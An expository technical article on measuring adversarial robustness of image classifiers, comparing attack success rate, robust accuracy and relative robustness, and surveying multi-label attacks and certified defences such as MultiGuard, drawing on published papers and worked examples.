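Suppose a classifier's top label matches the dataset label for 80 of 100 images. An attack then changes the top label on 72 of those 80 and on 15 of the other 20. One study could report that the attack succeeded 90% of the time and another that it succeeded 87% of the time, while a benchmark would give the classifier a robust accuracy of 8%. All three figures are correct, but they differ in how they treat the 20 images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. Those 20 include many of the images whose salient label is not the top label.

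### Images that are wrong before the attack

The 90% is 72 out of 80. This *attack success rate* leaves out every image that the classifier got wrong to begin with:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{images right before the attack and wrong after it}}{\text{images right before the attack}}$$

*SOUNDBREAK* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on models that process sound and video, uses this definition. The restriction to correct predictions is much older. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (Cao and Gong, 2017) also starts from images that the classifier labels correctly, but its success rate has a different denominator. For a targeted attack, the rate is the share of generated images to which the classifier gives the intended label.

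Leaving out images that the classifier already gets wrong avoids crediting the attacker with existing errors. It also removes cases in which an attack counts as successful without any perturbation. The drawback is that each classifier is tested on different images. A classifier that gets only 60 images right is attacked on just those 60, which are probably the easier ones. Ozbulak and colleagues kept only the images that all the classifiers get right, which gave every classifier the same test set but discarded 62% of the validation set.

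*Robust accuracy* is the share of all test images for which the classifier gives the dataset label and the attack fails to change it. In the example this is 8 out of 100. The 20 images that the classifier misclassified from the start count as failures, although nobody attacked them.

Most of the robust accuracies in recent papers come from AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that Croce and Hein introduced along with their difference of logits ratio. Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less is more*, call it a widely recognised standard, and the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank classifiers. Two of the attacks are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD) that adjust their own step size. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs only the classifier's scores.

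Croce and Hein define adversarial examples only for images that the classifier labels correctly, but they report robust accuracy over the whole test set, or over 1,000 validation images for ImageNet. The software first runs the classifier on the unaltered images and counts the misclassified ones as failures. It then runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that survived the previous ones, and counts an image as a failure if any attack succeeds.

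Initial errors can make up a large part of the failures counted in robust accuracy. Croce and Hein used attacks with a budget of 4/255 to test an ImageNet classifier that its developers had trained to resist attacks. It classified 63.4% of the unaltered images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 27.6%. On 1,000 images, this means 724 failures, including 366 images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. The attack success rate would count only the other 358 failures, out of the 634 images it initially got right, giving 56%.

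Robust accuracy and the share of correct answers that an attack changes can rank classifiers differently. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists AutoAttack results for leading ImageNet models on RobustBench. MixedNUTS, which combines several classifiers, has a robust accuracy of 58.3%, compared with 57.3% for Swin-L. But AutoAttack changed 28.1% of MixedNUTS's correct answers and only 26.8% of Swin-L's. MixedNUTS still has the higher robust accuracy because it classified more of the unaltered images correctly, 81.1% compared with 78.2%.

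FAB and one of AutoAttack's PGD versions are targeted attacks, which matters a great deal for the soldier in the spiked helmet. For each image, they try in turn to reach each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores on the unaltered image. Croce and Hein chose this approach because it works. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (two collections of very small photographs) and ImageNet, the targeted PGD version gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted one in almost every comparison. For the ImageNet classifier above, robust accuracy was 32.0% with the untargeted version and 27.7% with the targeted one.

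If the soldier image's dataset label and the classifier's top label are both "pickelhaube", and "military uniform" ranks second, then "military uniform" is the first of AutoAttack's nine targets. AutoAttack perturbs the image to make the classifier output "military uniform", the label people would choose. If the attack succeeds, the classifier's robust accuracy goes down.

### Change from the classifier's own answer

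The 87% in the example counts every changed prediction, 72 + 15 out of 100, whether or not the original prediction was right. Xie and colleagues report the complement, here 13%, which they call *relative robustness*. They count an attack as successful if the classifier's prediction on the altered image differs from its prediction on the unaltered one.

They needed relative robustness because their test images had no ImageNet labels. They built the test set, CC1M, from a larger collection of captioned web images, keeping a million after removing dead links, icons and statistical outliers. Xie and colleagues call relative robustness a weaker measure than robust accuracy, the standard one, because it also counts incorrect predictions. In the example, the extra five points are wrong answers that the attack failed to change. For the same attack and images, relative robustness can never be lower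 than robust accuracy.

The relative robustness of five leading models fell from above 59% on ImageNet to below 19% on CC1M, a set of web images. Xie and colleagues conclude that small tests overstate robustness. They may be right, but many of the CC1M images probably don't show any of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and a classifier has to name one anyway. These answers are likely to have narrow margins and change easily. Xie and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch between the two image sets and ran an extra test with CLIP, a model that matches images to captions.

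Measured robustness also depends on the strength of the attack. On a sample of 10,000 CC1M images, PGD with cross-entropy left 29.5% of MixedNUTS's predictions unchanged. Xie and colleagues' own attack, which uses the gap between two probabilities as its loss, left 17.4% unchanged, and AutoAttack left 16.6%.

When the classifier is already wrong, an attack may accidentally change its prediction to the dataset label. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort images into five groups that separate such cases from other changed predictions. They studied synthetic corruptions and photographs of screens and prints, but the groups apply equally well to attacks. The table shows how many of the 100 images fall into each group, assuming that 3 of the 15 changes among the initially wrong images were to the dataset label.

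| Group | Before | After | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful flip | right | wrong | 72 |
| Correction | wrong | right | 3 |
| Changed error | wrong | a different wrong label | 12 |
| Persistent error | wrong | the same wrong label | 5 |
| Retained correctness | right | right | 8 |

The accuracy on the altered images is now 11%, because the three corrections count as right answers. Robust accuracy as AutoAttack computes it is still 8%, because the software never alters an image the classifier already got wrong, so it can't correct one by accident. Two papers that both report "accuracy under attack" may therefore differ by three points only because one of them counts these corrections.

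The usual summary figures are accuracy before the attack, accuracy after it and the share of labels that changed. Wei and colleagues note that these three figures aren't enough to work out the size of each group. If they are 80%, 11% and 87%, for example, harmful flips (correct to wrong) could make up anywhere from 69% to 78% of the images. Finding the exact share requires a record of both predictions for each image.

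Scores can also change a lot without moving an image to another group. Wei and colleagues point out that a prediction may stay correct while its confidence drops below the level at which a system accepts it. The score of a label that was never first can also drop without changing the image's group. The soldier image counts as retained correctness as long as "pickelhaube" stays on top, however far an attack lowers the score for "military uniform".

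### Where the changed predictions land

Suppose 18 of the 72 harmful flips end on another valid label for the picture. The attack success rate is still 90%, but only 54 of the 80 attacked images (67.5%) show an error that a person would recognise.

Ozbulak and colleagues looked at where real attacks send predictions. They made adversarial images from the 19,025 photographs that seven classifiers all got right, using PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack with a confidence margin of 20. They then tested whether images made on one classifier fooled the others. This gave 289,244 successful transfers, about 15 per photograph. In 59.6% of them, the new label had been in the fooled classifier's top 3 for the unaltered photograph, and in 71.1% it had been in the top 5. Since the top place belonged to the correct label, the top-5 figure means that 71.1% of the new labels came from just four candidates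 out of 999. (A count in the paper's text would make it 74.6%, but both the table and the abstract have 71%.)

Many of the new labels were also close in meaning to the old ones. The table gives the share of successful transfers in which the new label stayed in the same group of categories.

| Group | Categories in the group | Successful transfers | New label in the same group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 53,294 | 84.6% |
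| Birds | 59 | 22,402 | 71.4% |
| Felines | 13 | 3,895 | 51.3% |
| Crustaceans | 9 | 2,035 | 46.9% |

A new label is more likely to fall in a large group by chance. A label drawn at random from the 999 wrong ones would be a canine 13% of the time and a feline only 1.2% of the time, yet half of the new labels for feline images were still felines. Canine photographs also affect the overall figures disproportionately. They make up 13% of the source images but 18% of the successful transfers, because they fooled other classifiers more often than average.

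Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that a large share of these successes are plausible misclassifications, but a plausible label can still be wrong. If a picture shows one Norfolk terrier, "Norwich terrier" is wrong, however similar the two breeds are. Beyer and colleagues' raters also accepted classifiers' second and third predictions much less often than the first. The 71.1% figure therefore greatly overestimates the share of harmless swaps.

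Two features of the experiment limit how far its results generalise. The attacker had no access to the classifiers it fooled, so the new label depended heavily on which classes those classifiers already tended to confuse. A white-box attacker can promote labels from much further down the ranking, as the cross-entropy attacks in Ganeshan and colleagues' comparison did. The filter also favours easy pictures. Classifiers do worse on photographs of several objects, so requiring seven correct answers probably removed many images in which an attack could switch the label from one object in the picture to another.

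### Weighing mistakes by their meaning

One response is to give errors different weights. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez, 2021) uses wildlife photographs of 1,010 species, arranged in a tree with eight levels. The distance between two species is the height of their lowest common ancestor, which is 1 if they share a genus and larger if they share only a family or an order. The *average mistake* is the mean distance between the correct and predicted species over all misclassified images.

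They also built attacks that use the tree. One of them, the *greater hierarchical attack*, changes the cross-entropy loss so that the softmax sum includes only the correct label $y$ and the labels at a distance $d$ of at least $h$ from it:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{e^{z_y} + \sum_{j:\, d(y,j) \ge h} e^{z_j}}$$

The attack then gains nothing by raising a nearby label. With the soldier's logits from the worked example, an ordinary cross-entropy attack on "pickelhaube" sends 71% of its upward push to "military uniform" and 16% to "rifle". If a tree puts helmets and uniforms close together under clothing, and the sum therefore leaves out "military uniform", that label gets no push and "rifle" gets 55%.

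The *lower* version instead includes only nearby labels. A third attack, the *node-based* one, tries to change the ancestor, such as the family, by treating all the species under it as one label.

As intended, the lower attack produced milder errors and the greater attack more severe ones. The node-based attack produced the most severe errors, with an average distance 0.86 to 1.67 levels higher than ordinary PGD, but it changed fewer predictions. So there is a trade-off between how often an attack succeeds and how severe the errors are, and a success rate doesn't measure severity.

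Like robust accuracy, the average mistake includes errors that the classifier made before the attack. Jeanneret and colleagues attacked only images that the classifier got right, but their average covers every wrong answer. A classifier with ordinary adversarial training was right on 29.6% of images before PGD and on 11.1% afterwards. About 79% of the errors in the second average were already there before the attack, and the average mistake was 3.25 levels both times. To compare attacks, Jeanneret and colleagues also computed the average over the flipped images alone, which is more informative.

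Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, use a cut-off instead of a distance. An attack succeeds only if the original prediction was right and the new label belongs to a different broad group, such as an animal instead of a vehicle. They first measured how often errors stay within the correct group. On CIFAR-10, which has two groups, 84% of a standard classifier's errors on unaltered images stayed within it, as did 80% of its errors under PGD. On CIFAR-100, which has 20 groups, the figures were 34% and 37%. Choosing a group at random would give 50% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100.

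The two figures in each pair are similar, so in this respect PGD caused mistakes much like those the classifier makes by itself, but far more of them. To find out whether an attacker could force a label outside the correct group, Ma and colleagues ran a targeted attack on each such label in turn until one succeeded. This is practical with 100 labels but takes a lot of computation with 1,000.

Severity scores based on a tree of categories work well for species, where each photograph has one right answer and wrong answers differ only in how far off they are. They are much less suitable for ImageNet pictures in which people and classifiers choose different objects. If a photograph shows a terrier on a couch, the score would rate a change from the terrier's breed to "studio couch" as a worse error than a change to another breed of terrier, because the couch is much farther away in the tree. Yet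 "studio couch" names something in the picture, while the other breed is simply wrong.

### Counting several labels as correct

A list of the valid labels for each image, such as ReaL or ReImageNet, separates these cases directly. Let $V$ be the set of valid labels. The classifier makes a recognisable error only when its top label is outside $V$, so an attack that aims for such an error has to make this margin negative:

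$$m_V = \max_{j \in V} z_j - \max_{j \notin V} z_j$$

For the soldier, $V$ contains "pickelhaube" and "military uniform", and the label with the highest logit outside $V$ is "rifle". With the logits from the worked example, the margin is 5.0 − 2.5 = 2.5, while the ordinary margin of "pickelhaube" over "military uniform" is 1.0. The attack therefore has to close a logit gap two and a half times as large.

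Running an ordinary attack and rescoring its results, as with the 67.5% above, takes less work but makes the classifier look too robust. An ordinary attack may stop once the classifier predicts "military uniform". Rescoring counts this as a failed attack, even though the attack might have reached "rifle" with the rest of its budget. The 67.5% is therefore only a lower limit on the share of the 80 images on which an attacker could cause a recognisable error. An attack on $m_V$ would probably give a higher figure, but that would also be a lower limit, because a stronger attack might succeed on more images.

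Two recent robustness studies use ReaL labels, but neither appears to count how many successful attacks end on a valid label. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, retrained a ResNet-50 on attacked images, with and without extra labels that mark which images were altered. They list three error rates for each version, in per cent:

| Training | Dataset labels, unaltered images | ReaL labels | PGD attack |
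|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.9 | 19.4 | 94.1 |
| Adversarial | 32.2 | 29.0 | 70.3 |
| Adversarial with extra labels | 26.7 | 24.3 | 32.7 |

The ReaL figures stand apart from the attack figures and are close to those for unaltered images, so they almost certainly describe unaltered images too. Adversarial training raised the error by 11.3 points when measured against the dataset labels, but by 9.6 points against the ReaL labels. Some of the added errors may therefore be answers that people would accept, although the comparison is rough because ReaL has no labels for some images.

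The 32.7% in the last row looks too low. Amerehi and Healy used a budget of 0.03, which is nearly 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The best models in Xie and colleagues' list fail on about 42% of images at half that budget. A stronger attack than 40 steps of PGD, such as AutoAttack, would probably find many more errors.

Wei and colleagues also ran checks with ReaL labels, but on corrupted and rephotographed images, and their five groups assume that each image has a single correct label. When images can have several valid labels, there is a sixth group, in which the classifier switches from one valid label to another. With only one label counted as correct, such a switch is recorded as a harmful flip if the first label was the dataset label, as a correction if the second was, and as a changed error if neither was.

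### Why a harmless swap might still count

Counting every changed prediction has a good argument behind it. The perturbation is too small to alter what the picture shows, so a stable classifier should give the same answer before and after. If the answer changes, something irrelevant to the picture caused the change, whatever the new label means. Ozbulak and colleagues' definition of an adversarial perturbation follows this reasoning, but they ask whether a switch between two brown dog breeds should count as much as a misread road sign.

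A change of label can also matter when both labels are valid. A program that searches for "pickelhaube" will miss the soldier if the classifier's label changes to "military uniform".

The argument is weaker for near-ties. In the photograph of the sundae, "ice cream" was barely ahead of "chocolate sauce", so almost any perturbation might reverse their order. A classifier that must give a single answer has to switch between the two labels somewhere, and a picture that shows both is a reasonable place to do so. A different classifier that gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.95 would look more robust on this picture without having recognised its contents any better.

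If instability is what matters, a change from one wrong label to another counts as much as a change from a right label to a wrong one. This supports measuring relative robustness on all images, including the 20 that were wrong at the start, rather than leaving those out or counting them as failures without an attack. Robust accuracy mixes instability with correctness, because it counts an image as a success only if the first answer matches the dataset label and the attack does not change it.

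### When people's label is not the top label

When people and the classifier disagree about an image, a rule's treatment of it depends on which answer matches the dataset label. The label matches the classifier's answer for the soldier, but it matches the answer people would give for the french horn that a classifier took for a cornet.

| Rule | Soldier: top label "pickelhaube", people say "military uniform" | Horn: top label "cornet", people say "french horn" |
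|---|---|---|
| Success rate on correct images | Attacked; a switch to "military uniform" is a success | Dropped |
| Robust accuracy | Attacked; a switch to "military uniform" is a failure of the classifier | A failure without any attack |
| Relative robustness | Attacked; a switch to "military uniform" is a failure | Attacked; a switch to "french horn" is a failure |
| Distance in a tree | A switch to "military uniform" is a mild error if the tree groups the two | Dropped from the attack, but Jeanneret and colleagues' average includes it |
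| Several valid labels | A switch to "military uniform" is harmless | An error from the start, because there is no cornet |

In the soldier example, the first three rules count a harmless change to the label people prefer the same way as a change to "hammer". Relative robustness also gives an odd result in the horn example, because the classifier loses credit for switching to the correct label.

The picture of a school bus has the dataset label "passenger car", so a classifier that answers "school bus" agrees with people but not with the dataset. A study that attacks only correctly classified images leaves the picture out, while robust accuracy counts it as a failure. Volkov and colleagues count about 12% of ImageNet's labels as wrong. At that rate, even a classifier that never named anything absent from a picture could not have a robust accuracy above roughly 88%.

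Robustness benchmarks usually keep an image only if the classifier's top label is the dataset label. This filter also skews any study of lower-ranked salient labels, because if people disagree with the classifier on a remaining image, they also disagree with the dataset. These disagreements mostly involve pictures with several objects, overlapping names or a wrong dataset label. The filter removes all the cases in which the classifier simply misread the object. A result from the remaining images, for example on how large a perturbation it takes to push the salient label from rank 2 to rank 10, might not hold for those cases.

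## Multi-label classifiers: switching off one label among several

A multi-label classifier can assign several labels to the same photograph, such as "pickelhaube", "military uniform" and "rifle". An attack on "person" succeeds when the score for "person" drops below its threshold, whichever label ranks first. This avoids most of the difficulty of attacking a second-ranked label. But different labels can still depend on the same pixels, and an attack on one often changes the scores of others.

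### What a threshold changes

Suppose a multi-label classifier gives the image of the soldier the logits from the worked example, 5.0 for "pickelhaube", 4.0 for "military uniform" and 2.5 for "rifle". The sigmoid turns these into scores of 0.993, 0.982 and 0.924, so with a threshold of 0.5 the classifier reports all three labels. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, so an attacker has to lower the "military uniform" logit by 4 to remove that label. Raising the "pickelhaube" logit by 2 cut the softmax probability of "military uniform" to a fifth of its original value, but it doesn't change the "military uniform" score here.

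The usual loss for multi-label classifiers is *binary cross-entropy*. For a label that is present, it equals $-\log \sigma(z_s)$, which depends only on that label's logit, $z_s$. Its derivative is $\sigma(z_s) - 1$ with respect to that logit and zero with respect to every other, so raising another label's logit does not increase the loss. For "military uniform", however, the derivative is only −0.018, compared with −0.76 under softmax.

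For a multi-label classifier, the relevant margin is the label's distance to the threshold. "Military uniform" ranks second but has a margin of +4, so a margin attack doesn't return the image unaltered. It would do that only if the label were already off.

Some multi-label systems have no thresholds and always return the k labels with the highest scores, so a label's rank still determines whether it appears. An annotation tool that suggests a fixed number of tags works this way.

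### Removing "person" and adding "sheep"

In *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*, Song, Jin and colleagues (2019) let the attacker choose one set of labels to switch and another to keep. They tested the attack on VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object, using a network retrained to score each label separately.

Their classification attack, ML-CW, extends the Carlini-Wagner attack. If $r$ is the perturbation and $f_i$ is the score of label $i$ on the altered image, it minimises

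$$\|r\| + \lambda \left( \sum_{i \in \mathrm{off}} \max(0, f_i - 0.5) + \sum_{i \in \mathrm{on}} \max(0, 0.5 - f_i) \right)$$

where "off" and "on" are the labels that should be absent and present after the attack. A label stops contributing once it is on the correct side of its threshold.

The ranking attacks do not use the threshold. They require every label in "off" to score below every label in "on". The simpler version, Rank I, can be satisfied before the attack starts. Suppose three labels score 0.01, 0.98 and 0.99, and the attacker wants to remove the second and keep the third. The order is already correct, so the loss is zero and the second label stays on. Rank II fixes this by also requiring a removed label to score below the labels that were absent from the start, and an added label to score above those that were already present.

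For the main comparison, Song and colleagues removed "person", the most common label, from 100 images that also showed something else, and added "sheep", the rarest label, to 100 images without a sheep. Before the attacks, the classifier got every label right on all of these images. The fourth column counts the changes among the 1,900 other labels (19 per image), and the last column gives the root-mean-square change in pixel values on a scale of 0 to 255.

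| Task | Attack | Target label switched | Other labels changed | Perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove "person" | ML-CW | 93% | 6 | 1.57 |
| Remove "person" | Rank I | 2% | 22 | 0.14 |
| Remove "person" | Rank II | 100% | 0 | 5.21 |
| Add "sheep" | ML-CW | 92% | 6 | 1.93 |
| Add "sheep" | Rank I | 17% | 8 | 3.04 |
| Add "sheep" | Rank II | 85% | 35 | 3.49 |

Rank I barely changed the images when removing "person", because it could stop as soon as "person" scored just below the other objects in the picture. Rank II removed the label every time, but its perturbation was more than three times as large as ML-CW's.

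Rank II was better at removing labels than at adding them because most labels are absent from any given picture. The absent labels score under 0.5, so "person" has to fall below 0.5 to rank below them all. "Sheep" only has to rank above the one or two labels that are present, and their scores can drop below 0.5 during the attack. "Sheep" can therefore rank first with a score of 0.4 and still be off. This may also explain the 35 side effects, if the labels that "sheep" outranked fell below the threshold.

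ML-CW left most "person" scores just under 0.5 and most "sheep" scores just over it, much as DeepFool stops at the boundary between two labels. Such results are fragile, and the scores moved back towards their original values when Song and colleagues saved the altered images as JPEG files.

### Switching many labels at once

Because the labels don't compete, an attacker can also try to change all of them. When Song and colleagues tried to reverse all 20 labels, ML-CW failed to reverse 55% of them on VOC 2007 but only 5% on the similar VOC 2012. In *JMA*, Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe an attack that can set as many as 10 of 20 labels to values the attacker chooses, and they say earlier methods could not do this. That is hard to reconcile with the VOC 2012 result, unless they mean with smaller perturbations or for arbitrary combinations of labels.

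Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models*, tried to switch on as many labels as possible. One of their two classifiers, trained on the COCO dataset, output all 80 labels on every test image after an iterative attack with momentum. Single-step gradient attacks seldom added more than a few labels to its output. On the other classifier, no attack produced all 80 labels, but ML-CW always produced at least 65.

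An attack like this can make a label useless without removing it. If the classifier outputs "person" along with 79 other labels, the attack has failed by the removal criterion because the score for "person" is above its threshold, but the user learns nothing from the list.

Attacking every label at once is inefficient when the perturbation budget is small. In an example from van Thiel's *Champagne Taste on a Beer Budget*, such an attack raised most of the 80 scores, but 14 of them ended between 0.4 and 0.5, too low to change the output. Van Thiel proposes two remedies. The first attacks only a subset of labels that are easy to switch together, and it increased the number of switched labels by up to 131%. The second changes the loss to favour labels that can cross the threshold within the budget, and it increased the number by up to 61%.

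### Pushing the true labels out of the top k

For systems that return a fixed number of labels, Hu, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *TkML-AP*, designed an attack that tries to push all of an image's true labels out of the top k. If $Y$ is the set of true labels, $z$ the perturbation and $f_{[k+1]}$ the score at rank k + 1, their loss is

$$\max\left(0,\; \max_{j \in Y} f_j(x+z) - f_{[k+1]}(x+z)\right)$$

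It reaches zero when even the highest-scoring true label is outside the top k. A score selected by its rank is awkward to optimise, so the attack instead minimises an upper bound, the average lead of the highest-scoring true label over all labels ranked below k. The objective also penalises the size of the perturbation.

This is the multi-label counterpart of the top-k attacks on single-label models. Hu and colleagues tested it on 1,000 images each from VOC 2012 (20 labels, with an average of 1.43 per image) and COCO 2014 (80 labels, with an average of 3.67 per image). They also tried to fill the top k with chosen false labels. The right-hand columns show the hardest version, in which the chosen labels were the lowest-scoring ones.

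| k | True labels pushed out, VOC | True labels pushed out, COCO | Lowest k labels put in, VOC | Lowest k labels put in, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.6% | 100% | 75.8% | 91.4% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 100% | 66.6% | 87.2% |
| 10 | 98.3% | 100% | 57.0% | 73.1% |

The success rate for pushing labels out hardly falls as k grows, although the average perturbation on VOC increases by about a quarter. Filling the top k becomes much harder. On VOC with k = 10, the attacker has to move the bottom half of the list above the top half.

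The near-perfect rates in the left-hand columns overstate how often the true labels disappear. The loss is designed to remove all of them, but the attack stops, and counts as a success, as soon as the top k includes a wrong label and omits a true one. Suppose a picture shows a person, a car and a horse. If the top 3 becomes "person", "car" and "dog", the attack has succeeded, although two of the three true labels are still there. This matters little for pictures with one label, but more for COCO.

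The labels that do leave the top k also tend to stay close to it. Hu and colleagues took the images made for k = 3 and scored them as if the system returned five labels. The success rate dropped from 99.6% to 3.6% on VOC and from 100% to 26.5% on COCO. With ten labels, it was 0.3% on VOC and 3.9% on COCO. So on almost every VOC image, a user who saw five labels instead of three would find all the true labels again.

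*Multi-label Adversarial Attack with New Measures and Self-paced Constraint Weighting*, by Su, Wu and Zhu, replaces the yes-or-no criterion with a fraction. For systems that return k labels, they divide the number of true labels still in the top k by the number of true labels or by k, whichever is smaller. The attack that left "person" and "car" in the top 3 has a failure degree of 2/3. For systems with thresholds, they use the share of true labels that still score at least 0.5.

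The fraction of labels removed is a suitable measure for an attacker who wants to remove as many as possible, but it can rise even when the attack does worse on the label that matters. Su and colleagues give the example of a picture with a person, a motorbike and a boat. An attack that weighted all three labels equally left their scores at 0.62, 0.55 and 0.38, so it removed only "boat". When they reduced the weight on "person", the hardest of the three to remove, the scores became 0.87, 0.39 and 0.37. The attack then removed two labels, but "person" was further above its threshold than before. Anyone studying attacks on a particular label should therefore report the results for that label separately.

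### Removing "bicycle" without removing the cyclist

Mahmood and Elhamifar, in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, attack the label "bicycle" in a picture of a bicycle and a person. The classifier also reports "wheeled vehicle", "vehicle" and "organism". The attack removes "bicycle", but "vehicle" and "wheeled vehicle" stay on until the budget reaches 0.2. Above 0.125, the attack also changes "person", which was not a target, probably because people and bicycles often appear together in the training pictures. No budget therefore removes the bicycle and its two broader categories while leaving the person alone. (These budgets are over ten times the 0.01 in the main experiments, so the example shows the problem in an extreme form.)

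A defender could use the remaining labels to detect the attack. Mahmood and Elhamifar arrange the labels in a tree, mostly using WordNet, and call an output consistent if every broad category that is on has at least one of its subcategories on. An output with "vehicle" on but no specific kind of vehicle is therefore inconsistent. But the check relies on a complete list of labels. VOC has no label for tractors, so if a classifier correctly output only "vehicle" for a picture of a tractor, the check would wrongly flag an attack.

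Mahmood and Elhamifar (2022), in *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency*, had already measured how often removing one label breaks this rule. They used three classifiers and two datasets, VOC and the larger NUS-WIDE. When the attack targeted only the chosen label, between 37% and 95% of the successful attacks left an inconsistent output. Adding a penalty to keep all the other labels fixed raised this share in five of the six comparisons, with 84% to 95% inconsistent, because keeping "vehicle" on while removing the label for the only vehicle produces the contradiction that the defender looks for.

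Another drawback of the penalty is that changes that remove the target often disturb the labels the penalty protects, so the two parts of the loss partly cancel each other. This gets worse with more labels. On OpenImages, which has 9,600 labels, the success rate of the penalised attack dropped sharply as the number of target labels grew.

The newer attack by Mahmood and Elhamifar deals with both problems:

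1. It expands the target into a consistent set. Starting from "bicycle", it moves up the tree and adds each broader category unless another of its subcategories is still on. If the picture also shows a car, "vehicle" stays on. It treats narrower categories in the same way, moving down.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss on this set, and separately the gradient $g$ of the loss on all the other labels.
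3. It removes from each step the part that lies along $g$, by multiplying the step by $I - gg^\top / \|g\|^2$. The remaining step is perpendicular to $g$, so a small step leaves the loss on the other labels unchanged.

The next table gives the results of attacks on ML-GCN, a classifier that explicitly learns which labels occur together. Each attack had one target label and a budget of 0.01. "Consistent" is the share of all attacked images on which the attack switched the target label and left the output consistent. "Unrelated" is the average share of labels outside the consistent set that changed.

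| Attack | VOC: switched | VOC: consistent | VOC: unrelated | NUS-WIDE: switched | NUS-WIDE: consistent | NUS-WIDE: unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 100% | 75.5% | 4.9% | 99.7% | 43.5% | 1.5% |
| Penalty on other changes | 99.9% | 68.9% | 3.0% | 96.4% | 27.4% | 0.4% |
| Consistent set, perpendicular steps | 100% | 99.4% | 2.7% | 99.2% | 95.8% | 0.5% |

On the other two classifiers, the new attack was consistent on 85% to 99% of images. The three attacks have almost the same ordinary success rate on ML-GCN, and only the check on the other labels distinguishes them.

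A consistent output can still contain unwanted changes. The VOC tree has 35 labels, so a 2.7% change rate means nearly one unrelated label changed per image. On OpenImages, the attack with one target changed 0.32% of the unrelated labels, or about 30. The perpendicular step keeps only the *total* loss on the other labels constant, so one label can get worse while another improves. Even the total stays approximately constant only for small steps.

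### Labels that are wrong before the attack

Van Thiel shows a photograph of a person and a fire hydrant in which a classifier also reports a car (score 0.76) and an umbrella (0.85) that are not there. After an ML-CW attack meant to reverse as many labels as possible, all four labels were off and 74 others were on. Van Thiel counts every change from the classifier's original output, so this is 78 changes out of 80 labels, including the two that corrected "car" and "umbrella".

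With several labels per picture, a classifier can be right about some and wrong about others before the attack. What switching a label means depends on whether the object is there:

| | Label on before the attack | Label off before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Object in the picture | Switching it off causes an error | Switching it on corrects a miss |
| Object not in the picture | Switching it off corrects a false report | Switching it on causes an error |

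Most attack studies use only images that the classifier labels correctly. One mistake among 80 labels can be enough to exclude an image, so pictures of several objects are underrepresented. The COCO images that Liu and colleagues attacked have 1.64 labels on average, compared with about 2.9 for the validation and training images together.

Song and colleagues suggest keeping such images and restricting the attack to the labels the classifier gets right. Hu and colleagues expect their attack to leave alone any true label that starts outside the top k. Both choices make sense for measuring new errors, but they leave open how to judge an attack on a label the classifier has already missed.

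Suppose "military uniform" has a logit of −1 for the soldier, which gives a score of 0.27. The label is already off, so the image meets the criterion "the label is off after the attack" before the attack begins. Counting the image as a success credits the attacker with the classifier's own mistake, and counting it as a failure makes the label look robust. It is better to leave such images out of the removal rate, state how many there are, and report their change in score separately.

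That change can matter in practice. If an attack lowers the logit to −4, the score falls from 0.27 to 0.018. With a threshold of 0.5, the label is off both before and after the attack. But an operator who needs to avoid missing uniforms might set the threshold at 0.2, and then the attack switches the label off. The same is true at every threshold between 0.018 and 0.27. For a whole test set, one can plot the share of images on which the attack switches the label off against the threshold. Like the fooling rate at rank K, this curve shows how far the label fell and doesn't depend on one cut-off.

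The comparison with random noise is just as necessary here, because a very small change to the image can push some labels across a threshold. Van Thiel attacked labels one at a time and found that those with scores close to the threshold were generally the easiest to switch. Labels that were common in the training data also tended to have higher scores in pictures where they were absent, so a false "person" may be easier to produce than a false "sheep", whatever the attack. Saving the image as a JPEG is another useful check, since a label that an attack lowered to 0.49 may return, while one lowered to 0.02 probably won't.

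### Guarantees for several labels

*MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) extends randomised smoothing to images with several true labels. Each noisy copy of the image votes for its k′ highest-scoring labels instead of only its top label, and the system returns the k labels with the most votes. With k′ = 2, a label that ranks second on every copy gets a vote from all of them.

MultiGuard guarantees that at least $e$ of the true labels stay in the top k under any perturbation of total size up to $R$. If fewer than $e$ true labels were in the top k, at least $k - e + 1$ false labels would be there. The guarantee therefore holds if the lowest possible vote share of the $e$-th strongest true label is higher than the highest possible vote share of the $(k - e + 1)$-th strongest false label. The full theorem tightens these limits by considering several labels together.

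Suppose k and k′ are both 2, and the true labels for the soldier are "pickelhaube", with votes from 95% of the copies, and "military uniform", with 90%. "Rifle", a false label in this version of the picture, gets 10%, and one other false label gets 5%. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the simpler form of the condition guarantees that both true labels stay in the top 2 for any perturbation smaller than 0.64, and that at least one stays for any perturbation up to 0.82.

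Between those two sizes, the guarantee doesn't specify which label survives, so an attacker might still remove "military uniform". One can apply the theorem to that label alone, but the guarantee is then usually weaker. The guarantee also covers only the top k votes, so the label's score could still fall below a threshold.

On VOC 2007, with k = 3 and perturbations of total size up to 0.5, MultiGuard guaranteed an average of 66.4% of each image's true labels. Certifying each label separately with the earlier top-k method guaranteed 51.6%. Both figures are for k′ = 1, so the improvement comes from considering the true labels together, since pushing two labels out at once is harder than pushing out either one. A larger k′ gave better results without an attack, but the guarantees shrank faster as the perturbation grew.

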